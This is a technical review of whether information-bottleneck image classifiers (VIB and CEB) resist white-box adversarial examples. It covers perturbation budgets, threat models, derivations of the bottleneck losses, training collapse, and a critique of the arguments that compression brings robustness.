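# Robustness of information-bottleneck classifiers to white-box adversarial examples

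## Background: adversarial examples and the information bottleneck

An information-bottleneck classifier is a neural network that learns to predict a label from an input, such as a photograph, while keeping as little information about that input as it can. Much of the interest in these networks comes from the vulnerability of ordinary classifiers to adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network mislabels them. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, reported that information-bottleneck classifiers withstood such images much better than ordinary networks did, even though they hadn't trained on any. Fischer and Alemi (2020), in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, found that on a standard set of small photographs, many of their information-bottleneck classifiers outperformed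 a network that had trained on adversarial examples, without losing accuracy on unaltered images.

That claim is now disputed, including by Alemi, who helped make it. In *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (2021), Korshunova, Stutz, Alemi and colleagues attacked such classifiers with stronger methods and concluded that bottlenecks alone are "not a strong defense strategy". They suspected that the earlier attacks had missed errors. New claims of robustness have still appeared since then. *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers* (2026) reports strong robustness for networks that recognise types of radio signal. *Is the Information Bottleneck Robust Enough?* (2025) argues that a new bottleneck method inherits the robustness of the 2016 one, but supports this with only a single-step attack,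 which is a weak test.

### Classifiers and their errors

A bottleneck classifier consists of an encoder, which computes a representation Z (a list of numbers) from the input X, and a decoder, which turns Z into a probability for each possible label Y. The decoder receives only Z, so a change to the input can flip the prediction only by changing Z. In many bottleneck classifiers, the encoder also adds random noise, so the same input gives a slightly different Z each time.

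Let f(x) be the label that the classifier finds most probable for an image x, and let y be the correct label. An attacker adds a perturbation δ, a small number for each pixel. In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants any wrong label, so that f(x + δ) ≠ y. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong label t in advance and wants f(x + δ) = t. Targeted attacks are harder and usually need larger perturbations, because the image must reach the region labelled t, which may not lie across the nearest boundary between classes. An attack that misses its target may still produce a wrong label, so the share of targeted attacks that fail can be well above the classifier's accuracy on the same perturbed images.

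Most of the experiments use three collections of images:

- MNIST contains handwritten digits from 0 to 9, in greyscale, at 28 by 28 pixels.
- CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, among them airplanes, cats, horses and trucks.
- ImageNet contains about a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

### How small is small

An attacker who could change an image without limit could replace a cat with a truck, and the classifier would be right to change its label. Every experiment therefore sets a perturbation budget ε, the largest change it allows, and a norm for measuring the perturbation δ. The two most common norms are L∞, the largest absolute change to any single pixel value, and L2, the Euclidean length of δ, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

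L∞ and L2 budgets constrain an attacker differently. Suppose pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, counting red, green and blue separately. An L∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value, but each by at most 0.031. Changing all of them by that maximum gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of about 1.74. An L2 budget of 1.74 allows this perturbation too, but it also allows changing three values from one end of the scale to the other and leaving the rest alone.

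The usual L∞ budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the attacker may change each by up to 8 (some papers write ε = 8). To most people the altered photograph usually looks like the original with faint grain. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, showed people images that a strong attack had altered within this budget, and estimated human accuracy at around 90%. They attributed the remaining 10% to images that no longer fitted their original label, so even a classifier as good as a person would not score 100% under this attack.

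On MNIST the budgets are much larger, commonly 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.3 the grey smudges are obvious, but the digit usually stays readable. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square. No classifier can then do better than guessing, which gives about 10% accuracy on ten classes.

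Norms are a crude measure of how noticeable a change is to people. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call the norm-bounded setting "highly limited" and a poor match for real threats. They still defend it, arguing that a classifier that fails against these small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones.

### What the attacker knows

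A budget is one part of a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The robustness claims for bottleneck classifiers concern the white-box threat model. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) gives a current version, in which the attacker knows the architecture, the weights, the loss function and the defence, and can compute gradients, which show how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel. The attacker acts only after training has finished and cannot alter the training data or the weights. A black-box attacker lacks this access to the classifier's internals and must work from its outputs or from a substitute network.

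The attacker is assumed to know this much because of an old principle of cryptography, that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. Carlini and colleagues add that when a defence uses randomness, as noisy encoders do, the defender may keep the individual draws secret if they are fresh for every prediction, but the attacker still knows the distribution they come from.

A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that it labels correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under attack, at a given budget. An image should count as robust only if no perturbation within the budget changes the answer. Researchers cannot try every perturbation, so in practice they run an attack and count the images that are still labelled correctly. The result is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, and a better attack can lower it. For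 example, one CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Its robust accuracy at 8/255 was 56.1% against an attack of one gradient step, 50.0% against seven steps and 45.8% against twenty. A robust accuracy therefore means very little unless the attack is named, and most of the dispute about bottleneck classifiers is about how the attacks used to test them worked.

### Adversarial training, the standard defence

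That network was itself the product of the standard defence, adversarial training. The idea is to attack the network throughout its training and have it learn from the results. Formally, training looks for weights θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where L is the loss and E is the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attack: find the perturbation that hurts most. The outer minimum is ordinary training, but on the perturbed images.

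Adversarial training makes networks more robust, but it lowers clean accuracy and requires more computation. An ordinary MNIST network trained by Mądry and colleagues labelled 99.2% of clean images correctly, but only 6.4% after a one-step attack at ε = 0.3. With adversarial training, the same design kept 98.8% clean accuracy and labelled 89.3% of images correctly under the strongest attack they tried. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 87.3%, and the network still misclassified more than half the test images under attack. Training takes longer because every step includes an attack. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with the usual ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as a normal step. Their best model, which was also trained on 300 million synthetic images, reached 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, at a time when the best clean accuracy was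 close to 100%.

*Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (Takahashi, Takeishi et al., 2026) still describes adversarial training as the strongest baseline defence, and adds bottleneck ideas to it instead of replacing it. A bottleneck was an appealing substitute because it seemed to offer robustness without using attacks during training, guessing which attack would come or losing clean accuracy.

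### Measuring information

What a bottleneck limits is mutual information, and that rests on entropy. The entropy H(Y) measures uncertainty about Y before anyone looks:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), in bits.

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Ten equally likely classes have log₂(10), about 3.3 bits. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.) The mutual information between two variables is the drop in uncertainty about one of them on learning the other:

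I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B),

where H(A|B) is the uncertainty about A that remains, on average, once B is known. It is zero when A and B are independent, and it comes out the same if A and B trade places.

*On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (Zaidi, Estella Aguerri and Shamai, 2020) exactly solves a binary case that illustrates this. Let X be a fair coin flip, and let Z be a copy of X that is wrong 10% of the time. The uncertainty about X is 1 bit before seeing Z and −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9, or 0.47 bits, afterwards. So I(Z;X) is 0.53 bits, which means the copy has lost almost half the information about X.

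### The bottleneck objective

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, wanted a definition of *relevant* information. Their example was speech. A transcript is far smaller than the recording, yet it preserves all the words, and whether the rest of the recording matters depends on what one wants to predict from it. A listener trying to identify the speaker would need quite different parts. They therefore brought in a second variable Y to settle what is relevant, and looked for a short code Z for X that preserves as much as possible about Y. In the form that most later work on classifiers uses, the objective is to choose the encoder so as to

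maximise I(Z;Y) − β I(Z;X).

The first term rewards a code that predicts the label, and the second imposes a penalty of β for each bit of information the code carries about the input.

The coin example illustrates the tradeoff between compressing X and predicting the label Y. Suppose Y agrees with X 90% of the time. We can then compare three encoders: an exact copy of X, a copy that is wrong 10% of the time, and a constant.

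| Encoder | I(Z;X) | I(Z;Y) | Objective at β = 0.1 | Objective at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| Copy with 10% errors | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When β is small, the exact copy is the best encoder. At β = 0.5 the noisy copy is better, because the penalty on the bits it discards is larger than their contribution to the prediction. From β = 0.64 upwards, no code in this example improves the prediction enough to offset its compression penalty, so the best encoder is the constant. Real networks can collapse in the same way when the compression is too strong.

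Labels in image classification are less noisy than this coin. Each training image has one label, so the image determines the label and I(X;Y) equals H(Y). For ten equally common classes, H(Y) is 3.3 bits, which is all a code needs to identify the class. A CIFAR-10 image, by contrast, is stored as 3,072 values of 8 bits each, or 24,576 bits. Neighbouring pixels are partly redundant, but thousands of bits remain even after good compression. Nearly all of them describe details such as the background, the lighting and the exact pose.

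Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, turned this into a criterion that he calls Minimum Necessary Information. A representation meets it when

I(X;Y) = I(X;Z) = I(Y;Z).

The code Z loses information that the task needs if I(Y;Z) is below I(X;Y), and it carries details that do not help if I(X;Z) is above I(X;Y). Fischer hypothesizes that this surplus information is a cause of adversarial vulnerability, a claim he offers for experimental testing and not as a theorem.

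With noise-free labels, the exact objective reaches this point for any β between 0 and 1. I(Z;Y) cannot exceed I(Z;X) or H(Y), so the best possible score is (1 − β)H(Y), and a code achieves it only by carrying exactly H(Y) bits, all of them about the label. But networks optimise an approximation of the objective, and their results depend heavily on β. Alemi and colleagues found that the error rate of their MNIST classifiers rose sharply once β passed about 0.01, where Z carried less than log₂(10) bits, too few to distinguish ten digits. Their best results came with 10 to 100 bits. On ImageNet, where distinguishing 1,000 classes takes about 10 bits, their most accurate bottleneck classifier used roughly 45 bits per image and reached 80.1% accuracy, compared with more than 10,000 bits and 78.9% without the penalty. These results show that a network can discard nearly all the information in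 an image and still classify it, but not whether it discards the information an attacker would use.

Papers differ in where they place β. Tishby and colleagues originally put it on the prediction term and minimised I(Z;X) − β I(Z;Y), and Fischer writes the bottleneck objective the same way. In that form, a larger β means less compression. It is equivalent to the form above if one takes the reciprocal of β, so a β of 100 in the original form is a β of 0.01 in the form above. From here on, β always multiplies I(Z;X), so a larger β means more compression. Some later papers instead set the strength of compression with a parameter ρ, where a smaller ρ means stronger compression.

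## How a bottleneck is built into a neural classifier

For the coin in the previous section, a few known probabilities were enough to work out both terms of the bottleneck objective. Photographs are harder. Written out, the compression term is

I(Z;X) = E[ log p(z|x) − log p(z) ],

where p(z|x) is the encoder's distribution over codes z for one image x, p(z) is the distribution of codes across all images, and E is the average over images and their codes. The encoder network supplies p(z|x). But p(z) is an average over every image that could occur, weighted by how likely each one is, and nobody has a formula for the probability of a photograph. The prediction term I(Z;Y) has the same problem. It requires p(y|z), the true chance of each label given a code, and finding that means weighing up all the images that could have led to z. Alemi and colleagues name two cases in which the calculation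 is feasible: when all the variables are discrete, and when they are jointly Gaussian. A neural network that reads images fits neither.

An encoder without noise maps each image to one exact point. If the inputs vary continuously, a point with unlimited decimal places can carry unlimited information, so I(Z;X) can be infinite. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018) mention this difficulty in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*. Adding noise to the codes makes images with nearly the same code hard to tell apart, which keeps the information finite. The classifiers in this section therefore all have a stochastic encoder, which maps each image to a distribution over codes.

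### The VIB loss

The variational information bottleneck (VIB) of Alemi and colleagues replaces each unknown distribution with one that a computer can evaluate. The replacement introduces an error, but the direction of the error is known. The tool for this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(p‖q) = E[ log p − log q ], averaged over draws from p,

which is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Logarithms are natural from here on, so information is in nats.

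For the prediction term, let the decoder network output its own estimate q(y|z) of the label probabilities. Since I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z), and H(Y|Z) is the average of −log p(y|z),

I(Z;Y) = H(Y) + E[log p(y|z)] ≥ H(Y) + E[log q(y|z)].

The inequality holds because the difference between the two sides is an average KL divergence between p(y|z) and q(y|z), which is never negative. H(Y) depends only on the data, so it does not affect training. The remaining term, −log q(y|z), is the cross-entropy loss that ordinary classifiers minimise. If ten labels are equally common and the decoder gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 on every image, H(Y) is 2.303 nats and the loss is 0.105 nats. The code must then carry at least 2.303 − 0.105 ≈ 2.2 nats of information about the label.

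For the compression term, choose a reference distribution r(z) to replace p(z). Then

I(Z;X) ≤ E[ KL( p(z|x) ‖ r(z) ) ],

and the bound is too high by exactly KL(p(z)‖r(z)), which is the mismatch between the reference and the real spread of codes. Putting the two bounds together gives the loss that the network minimises:

L_VIB = E[ −log q(y|z) ] + β E[ KL( p(z|x) ‖ r(z) ) ].

The bounds underestimate the information about the label and overestimate the information about the image, so a code never scores better on the loss than on the true objective.

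Alemi and colleagues use Gaussian distributions for both the encoder and the reference, which gives the KL term a simple formula. The encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each of the K numbers in the code, and the reference is a standard Gaussian N(0,1) in every coordinate. Each coordinate then adds

½ ( μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ² )

to the compression cost. The cost is zero only at μ = 0 and σ = 1, where the code for that coordinate is pure noise. Moving the mean away from zero raises the cost, and so does making the noise smaller. Those are also the two ways in which the encoder can make an image's code more distinctive.

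### Gradients through random noise

Training needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the encoder's weights, but the code is a random draw, and a random draw has no derivative. The reparameterisation trick, which Kingma and Welling had introduced for generative models, moves the randomness out of the way. Instead of drawing z from N(μ, σ²), the network draws ε from N(0,1) and computes

z = μ(x) + σ(x) · ε.

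The distribution of z is the same as before, but z is now an ordinary function of μ and σ, with ε held fixed. Suppose μ = 2, σ = 0.5 and the draw is ε = −0.6, so that z = 1.7. Raising μ by 0.1 moves z to 1.8, and raising σ by 0.1 moves it to 1.64. Backpropagation can therefore pass through the sampling step like any other layer and continue down to the pixels, which gives a white-box attacker the gradient with respect to the input.

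One draw per image already gives a gradient that is correct on average. Korshunova and colleagues averaged over 12 draws during training, which makes the estimate less noisy.

### The network of Alemi and colleagues

The encoder of the MNIST classifier in the 2016 paper passes the 784 pixel values through two layers of 1,024 units each and outputs 512 numbers. The first 256 are the means of the code values, and the other 256 become their standard deviations through the formula σ = ln(1 + e^(a−5)), where a is the raw output. This keeps σ positive and makes it start at about 0.007, so the network begins training with almost no noise. The decoder is a single linear layer from the 256 code values to ten class scores, followed by a softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities. Only 2,570 of the network's roughly 2.4 million weights belong to the decoder. Alemi and colleagues wanted the simplest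 possible decoder so that any benefit would come from the bottleneck, and they used no other regularisation. At β = 0.001 the test error was 1.13%, compared with 1.38% for an ordinary network.

At prediction time, the classifier can handle the noise in two ways. In stochastic mode, it draws several codes for the same image, decodes each and averages the resulting probabilities. In mean mode, it decodes only the mean μ. Alemi and colleagues averaged over 12 draws, a number they based only on an old saying that a dozen samples are enough. They reported that switching to mean mode had no noticeable effect on their adversarial results. Korshunova and colleagues, who built on the original code and used the same layer sizes, found that the two modes gave different results under attack. A robustness figure for a VIB classifier should therefore be reported with the mode used.

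For ImageNet, Alemi and colleagues ran every image through an existing network, Inception ResNet V2, and fed the 1,536 numbers from its second-to-last layer to the VIB encoder, which produced a code of 1,024 numbers. Most of the processing between pixels and code was therefore done by a network that had learned its features without a compression penalty. For CIFAR-10, Korshunova and colleagues put an 18-layer residual network in front of the same small encoder and trained the two together.

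### How many bits survive

After training, the KL term's average over images also gives an upper limit on how much information the code carries about the image. The bit counts in the previous section for the classifiers of Alemi and colleagues are limits of this kind. Their best MNIST results, at 10 to 100 bits, came with β between 0.001 and 0.01. A β of 0.01 left about 10 bits on MNIST and 45 on ImageNet, because β penalizes each unit of information without capping the total, and extra bits help more in a task with 1,000 classes.

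When β is close to zero, the noise reduces the network's accuracy with no offsetting benefit, so training shrinks σ towards zero and the classifier becomes nearly deterministic. On MNIST, these networks overfitted, with a test error well above the training error.

Alemi and colleagues also trained a version with a code of only two numbers and plotted the codes of 1,000 test images as ellipses, each covering 95% of the codes sampled for one image. As β increased, the ellipses grew relative to the distances between them. At β = 0.1, the ellipses of images from the same class overlapped heavily, so a sampled code revealed little about which image of a 3, for example, it came from, but the network still predicted the digit well. At a higher β, the classes also merged, and the code lost nearly all the label information. The two-number code tolerated a larger β than the 256-number code, whose error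 rose sharply above β = 0.01, so a value of β that works for one design may not suit another.

### The conditional entropy bottleneck

VIB penalises all information about the image, including the information about the label that the decoder needs. The conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB), which Fischer introduced, separates the two. Because the encoder sees only the image, Z has no access to the label except through X, and the information in the code splits exactly:

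I(Z;X) = I(Z;Y) + I(Z;X|Y).

I(Z;X|Y) is the residual information, meaning whatever the code still reveals about the image to someone who already knows the label. For a photograph of a cat it would include the pose and the sofa. Substituting the identity into the bottleneck objective gives

I(Z;Y) − β I(Z;X) = (1 − β) I(Z;Y) − β I(Z;X|Y).

Dividing by 1 − β does not change which code is best, so for any β below 1 the objective is equivalent to maximising

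I(Z;Y) − [β / (1 − β)] I(Z;X|Y).

Fischer and Alemi set β = σ(−ρ) = 1/(1 + e^ρ), where σ is now the sigmoid function and not a standard deviation. Then 1 − β = e^ρ/(1 + e^ρ), and the weight β/(1 − β) simplifies to e^(−ρ). The parameter ρ can be any real number, and compression gets weaker as it grows:

| ρ | β | Weight on residual information, e^(−ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.73 | 2.72 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
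| 1 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |

Residual information is no easier to compute than I(Z;X), and the remedy is again a reference distribution, but now one per class. Writing q(z|y) for the reference that belongs to label y,

I(Z;X|Y) ≤ E[ log p(z|x) − log q(z|y) ],

and the loss becomes

L_CEB = E[ −log q(y|z) + e^(−ρ) ( log p(z|x) − log q(z|y) ) ].

Readers of the original papers should check the signs in the losses. The preprint of Fischer and Alemi's paper omits the minus sign before log q(y|z) in the VIB loss, so minimizing the loss as printed would train the network to get labels wrong. The journal version restores this minus sign but adds another before the compression term, which would reward the network for keeping more information. Korshunova and colleagues print both losses correctly.

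The penalty in the conditional form can reach zero without harming the prediction, whereas I(Z;X) is zero only when the code carries no information about the image. *Oil-Painting Style Classification Using ResNet with Conditional Information Bottleneck Regularization* uses the conditional term for this reason, to discard lighting, background and canvas texture while keeping what distinguishes one style from another.

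### An example in one dimension

Take a code that consists of a single number, and suppose the encoder maps a certain image to N(2, 0.5²), a Gaussian with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5. Against VIB's reference N(0,1), the cost is

½ ( 2² + 0.5² − 1 − ln 0.5² ) = ½ ( 4 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386 ) ≈ 2.32 nats.

If the encoder uses more noise and outputs N(2,1), the KL term falls to ½ · 2² = 2 nats, all of which comes from the distance between the mean and zero.

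Now suppose the image shows a cat, and the reference for cats in a CEB classifier is N(1.8, 1). The penalty for the same code N(2, 1) is ½ (2 − 1.8)², or 0.02 nats. CEB penalizes only the 0.2 by which this cat differs from the average cat, and not the rest of the distance from zero, which all cats share.

The two penalties can also rank images differently. An unusual cat with the code N(0.5, 1) has a penalty of 0.125 nats under VIB, less than the typical cat's, because its code lies close to zero. Under CEB its penalty is ½ (0.5 − 1.8)², or 0.845 nats, over forty times the typical cat's. VIB's penalty pulls every code towards zero, so the prediction term has to keep the classes apart, whereas CEB's pulls each code towards the centre of its own class.

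Part of VIB's 2-nat penalty comes from a poor choice of reference. Suppose there are only two equally common classes, cats around 1.8 and dogs around −1.8. An equal mixture of N(1.8,1) and N(−1.8,1) would then be a better reference. Its density is everywhere at least half that of the cat reference, so the penalty for the typical cat is at most 0.02 + ln 2, or about 0.71 nats. The 0.02 is the residual information and the ln 2 (one bit) is the most the label can add, as expected from the identity behind CEB.

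Neither CEB nor VIB always gives the tighter bound on the bottleneck objective, although Fischer and Alemi described CEB as the tighter approximation. Geiger and Fischer (2020), in *A Comparison of Variational Bounds for the Information Bottleneck Functional*, constructed one case in which VIB's bound is tighter and another in which CEB's is. Which bound is tighter depends on which decoders and references the network can represent, and if these are flexible enough, both bounds come close to the exact objective. Geiger and Fischer concluded that tightness cannot explain why CEB classifiers had performed better in experiments. They hypothesized instead that a separate reference for each class might give the code useful properties that the bottleneck objective doesn't itself require. The example above is consistent with this hypothesis, since clustering by class is built into the CEB penalty.

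### Adding CEB to an existing network

The simplest form of CEB requires only a few changes to a standard classifier. Fischer and Alemi remove the final classification layer and treat the output of the layer below, f(x), as the mean of the code. They add independent N(0,1) noise to every coordinate and feed the result to a new linear classifier. They also learn a mean μ_y for each class, which is the centre of that class's reference. For ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network, the code has 2,048 numbers and ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the class means add about two million parameters.

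Since the encoder and the references all have unit variance, the loss averages out to

cross-entropy on the noisy code + ½ e^(−ρ) ‖f(x) − μ_y‖².

The penalty is the squared distance from the code to its class mean μ_y, and training moves each μ_y towards the average code of the images in that class. The noise is essential because without it the network could shrink the penalty to almost nothing by scaling all its codes down by a factor of a thousand and scaling up the classifier's weights to compensate. With noise of a fixed size, codes that lie too close together become indistinguishable, so the network has to keep some distance between them, which increases the penalty.

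Unit variance is a convenience that CEB's definition doesn't require. Fischer tested CEB on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. He used a code of four numbers and let the network learn the variances and correlations of both the code and the class references. His VIB models for comparison also had a learned reference, a mixture of 240 Gaussians, which is far more flexible than the single N(0,1) used in 2016.

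Another variant, Fischer and Alemi's "consistent classifier", replaces the separate classifier with label probabilities computed from the class references using Bayes' rule. When the variances are all one and the classes are equally common, it picks the class whose mean is nearest to the code.

At test time, Fischer and Alemi remove the noise and classify f(x) directly, so their published results are for mean mode. The classifier is then an ordinary deterministic network, and the bottleneck has affected only its weights.

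### The minimum necessary information point

At ρ = 0 the weight e^(−ρ) equals 1, so the loss penalizes a nat of residual information as much as it rewards a nat of label information. Fischer argues that this setting targets his Minimum Necessary Information criterion, under which the code carries all the information about the label and nothing else. By his account, models may keep more than that when ρ is above 0 and less when it is below 0. He also expects equal weights to give a more consistent model, because the information between code and label enters the CEB loss twice, once through the classifier and once through the class references, and unequal weights could lead to different estimates from the two.

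As the previous section explained, though, with noise-free labels the exact objective reaches the same point at any β between 0 and 1, and therefore at any ρ, not only at ρ = 0. Other codes score equally well only at the two ends. *The Convex Information Bottleneck Lagrangian* (2019) explains that at β = 0 there is no penalty for any amount of surplus information, and at β = 1 a code with only part of the label information scores as well as one with all of it. Kolchinsky and colleagues showed that the problem approximately persists when the labels are slightly noisy. So if the amount of information changes with ρ in practice, the cause must be an approximation: the restriction to Gaussian codes, the limits of the network, or training that stops short of the optimum.

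Fischer trained 60 networks on Fashion-MNIST, using CEB and VIB at seven values of ρ from −1 to 5, along with ordinary networks. With less compression, the codes kept more information about the input. At ρ = 0, both methods kept 2.3 nats, which is ln 10, exactly enough to identify one of ten classes. Fischer's estimate is a lower bound on I(Z;X), so the true value could be somewhat higher. VIB was noticeably less accurate than CEB at ρ = 0, and Fischer inferred that some of the information in VIB's codes was not about the label. CEB lost much of its accuracy when ρ was lowered to −1.

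CEB also makes the distance from this point easier to monitor. VIB's compression term should settle at I(X;Y), which is unknown for many data sets. CEB's residual information should settle at zero, so its current value directly measures the remaining surplus, provided the classifier is close to optimal.

### Training collapse

Under strong compression, training can end with a constant code, which ignores the image and leaves the classifier no better than chance. In *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck* (2019), Wu, Fischer and colleagues showed that this code can be the true optimum of the objective, even at a β far below 1, so the optimiser isn't always at fault. Noisy labels are one cause. In the coin example, the constant code became optimal at β = 0.64 when 10% of labels were wrong, and the same calculation gives 0.36 when 20% are wrong. *Intelligence, physics and information*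 (2020) reports a threshold close to this in real networks. With 20% label noise, VIB classifiers trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones learned nothing once β was above about 0.31 (the source gives the reciprocal, 3.25).

CIFAR-10 has nearly noise-free labels, so in theory a classifier could learn at any β below 1, but real networks collapse at much lower β. Fischer and Alemi trained 25 CEB classifiers on CIFAR-10, with ρ from −1 to 5 in steps of 0.25, and every classifier with ρ below 1 fell to chance accuracy. Korshunova and colleagues saw collapse most often at ρ = 1 for CEB and at β = 0.1 for VIB, and they excluded the collapsed runs from their results.

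Fischer and Alemi blame insufficient network capacity. Their ImageNet results give this some support. They couldn't train ResNet-50 at ρ = 0, and the much deeper ResNet-152 trained only after they switched off another form of regularisation and lowered the learning rate. Even then, it reached only about 72% accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Fischer trained a 62-layer network at ρ = 0 to 97.5% accuracy, but with a modified CEB objective, so depth may not be the whole explanation.

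Early in training, the code helps the decoder little, so the compression penalty can dominate before the network has learned anything worth keeping. The usual remedy is to start with almost no compression and increase it gradually. On CIFAR-10, Fischer and Alemi started at ρ = 100, lowered it to 10 over two passes through the data, and moved to the final value only once accuracy had passed 20%. They saw no sign that this warm-up harmed the final classifier. Korshunova and colleagues lowered ρ from 100 to its target over the first 4 of 1,000 passes for CEB, and raised β from 10⁻⁸ over the first 100 passes for VIB.

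The same effect can be useful for stopping a network from memorising random labels. When Fischer randomised the Fashion-MNIST labels, ordinary networks began to memorise them after about 40 passes through the data, while the CEB and VIB networks with ρ below 6 had still learned nothing after 100.

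## Why compression might resist attacks, and where the argument stops

Neither the VIB loss nor the CEB loss contains a term for an attacker, so any resistance a bottleneck classifier has to adversarial examples is a side effect. Alemi and colleagues suggested two sources for it, the noise in the encoder and the mathematical form of the classifier. Fischer suggested a third, discarding unneeded detail. Each argument is partly right, but none shows that compression makes a classifier robust. Even with only two input features, the best compressed code can also be the easiest to attack.

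### Noise in the code

With an ordinary encoder, the attacker only has to push a single point over a class boundary. Alemi and colleagues reasoned that small, idiosyncratic perturbations are less likely to get through a stochastic encoder, which maps each image to a distribution over possible codes. If the attacker shifts this distribution only slightly, it still overlaps almost completely with the original, so the decoder receives nearly the same codes.

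For a code of one number, this argument has an exact form. Let the noise have standard deviation σ, and let the attacker shift the mean by d. Whatever the decoder, the average probability of any label then changes by at most

erf( d / (2√2 σ) ),

where erf is the error function. A shift of 0.1σ changes it by at most 4 percentage points, so a classifier in stochastic mode that gives the right label a probability of 90% keeps its answer. A shift of 2σ can change it by 68 points.

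This protection depends on how far the code moves, but the attacker's budget limits only how far the pixels move. The encoder maps pixels to the code, and the VIB loss doesn't directly limit how sharply the encoder's means change between slightly different images. Small shifts also add up. An attacker who shifts each of 256 code values by 0.1σ moves the whole code by 1.6σ, which raises the limit on the change in probability from 4 points to 58. Random noise almost never produces shifts that align this way, but an attacker with access to the gradient can produce them. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) shows that robustness to random noise and robustness to adversarial perturbations are distinct properties of a classifier.

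If noise at prediction time were protecting the classifier, switching to mean mode should make it less robust. Alemi and colleagues saw no such effect, but Korshunova and colleagues found differences between the modes, so the question isn't fully settled. The noise could also help indirectly, since training with it makes the encoder keep the codes of different classes apart. But this separation applies to the images in the data, and doesn't determine how large a change in the pixels would move an image's code into another class.

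### A roughly quadratic classifier

Alemi and colleagues also reported a result that compression could not explain. Some of their MNIST classifiers withstood part of a strong attack even when β was almost zero, while the ordinary network failed on every image. They attributed this to the combination of a Gaussian encoder and a softmax decoder, which they showed is approximately quadratic. According to the theory they cite, quadratic classifiers have a greater capacity for robustness than linear ones.

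Their derivation starts from the class scores. Let s be the ten scores that the decoder computes from the mean code, π the probabilities that the softmax makes of them, and V the covariance of the scores that results from the noise. The log of an average is at least the average of the log. Combining this with a second-order Taylor expansion gives, for the average probability P(c) of class c,

log P(c) ≳ s_c − log Σₖ exp(sₖ) − ½ ( Σₖ πₖVₖₖ − πᵀVπ ).

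The first two terms are the prediction in mean mode. The last one is the correction for noise, and it is quadratic in π.

This is a weak basis for a claim about robustness. The correction lowers the log-probability of every class equally, so within the approximation it can't change which class ranks first. It also depends on the amount of noise, and Alemi and colleagues observed that σ shrinks towards zero as β does. The correction therefore vanishes in the case it was supposed to explain, unless the decoder's weights grow to compensate.

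The theory doesn't fit the networks very well either. It compares classifiers that are linear or quadratic in the input x. Here the quadratic form is in the softmax outputs, which come from an encoder that is already highly nonlinear in the pixels. The ordinary network has the same kind of encoder, so it isn't a linear classifier. The results of Fawzi and colleagues are also upper bounds on robustness, which depend on how distinguishable the classes are. A more flexible family of classifiers may have a higher bound, but training need not come close to it. Another possible explanation for the result at tiny β is that the attack missed errors, a problem Korshunova and colleagues later suspected in bottleneck results generally.

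### Less detail to manipulate

Only Fischer's argument concerns compression itself. If the code depends on the background of a photograph, an attacker can change the code by altering the background. Otherwise, the attacker has to alter something else. A code that meets Fischer's Minimum Necessary Information criterion keeps only the information the label requires.

His version relies on a distinction that Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) drew in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Some patterns that predict an image's label survive small perturbations, but a small perturbation can reverse others. The literature calls the second kind non-robust features, or brittle features for short. Fischer expects a minimal code to weigh each feature by its importance for predicting the label. To exploit a brittle feature, an attacker would then have to change it much more, possibly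 by more than the budget allows.

Fischer supports the value of compression for ordinary test images with a theoretical result by Shamir and colleagues (2010). It concerns the gap between the information a code carries about its training images and the information it carries about images in general. This gap is on the order of 2^I/√N, where I is the information on the training set in bits and N is the number of training images. Ignoring constants, with 60,000 images the gap is 0.04 bits for a 3.3-bit code and about 4 bits for a 10-bit code, so the guarantee weakens quickly as the code grows. The result applies only to new images from the same source as the training images. It doesn't cover an attacker's images, which don't come from that source, and Fischer only hypothesizes that compression improves robustness to them.

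An attack can succeed despite a narrow bottleneck because the attacker needs to pass little information through it. A code for ten classes must be able to represent any of the ten labels, and a wrong label takes no more bits than the right one.

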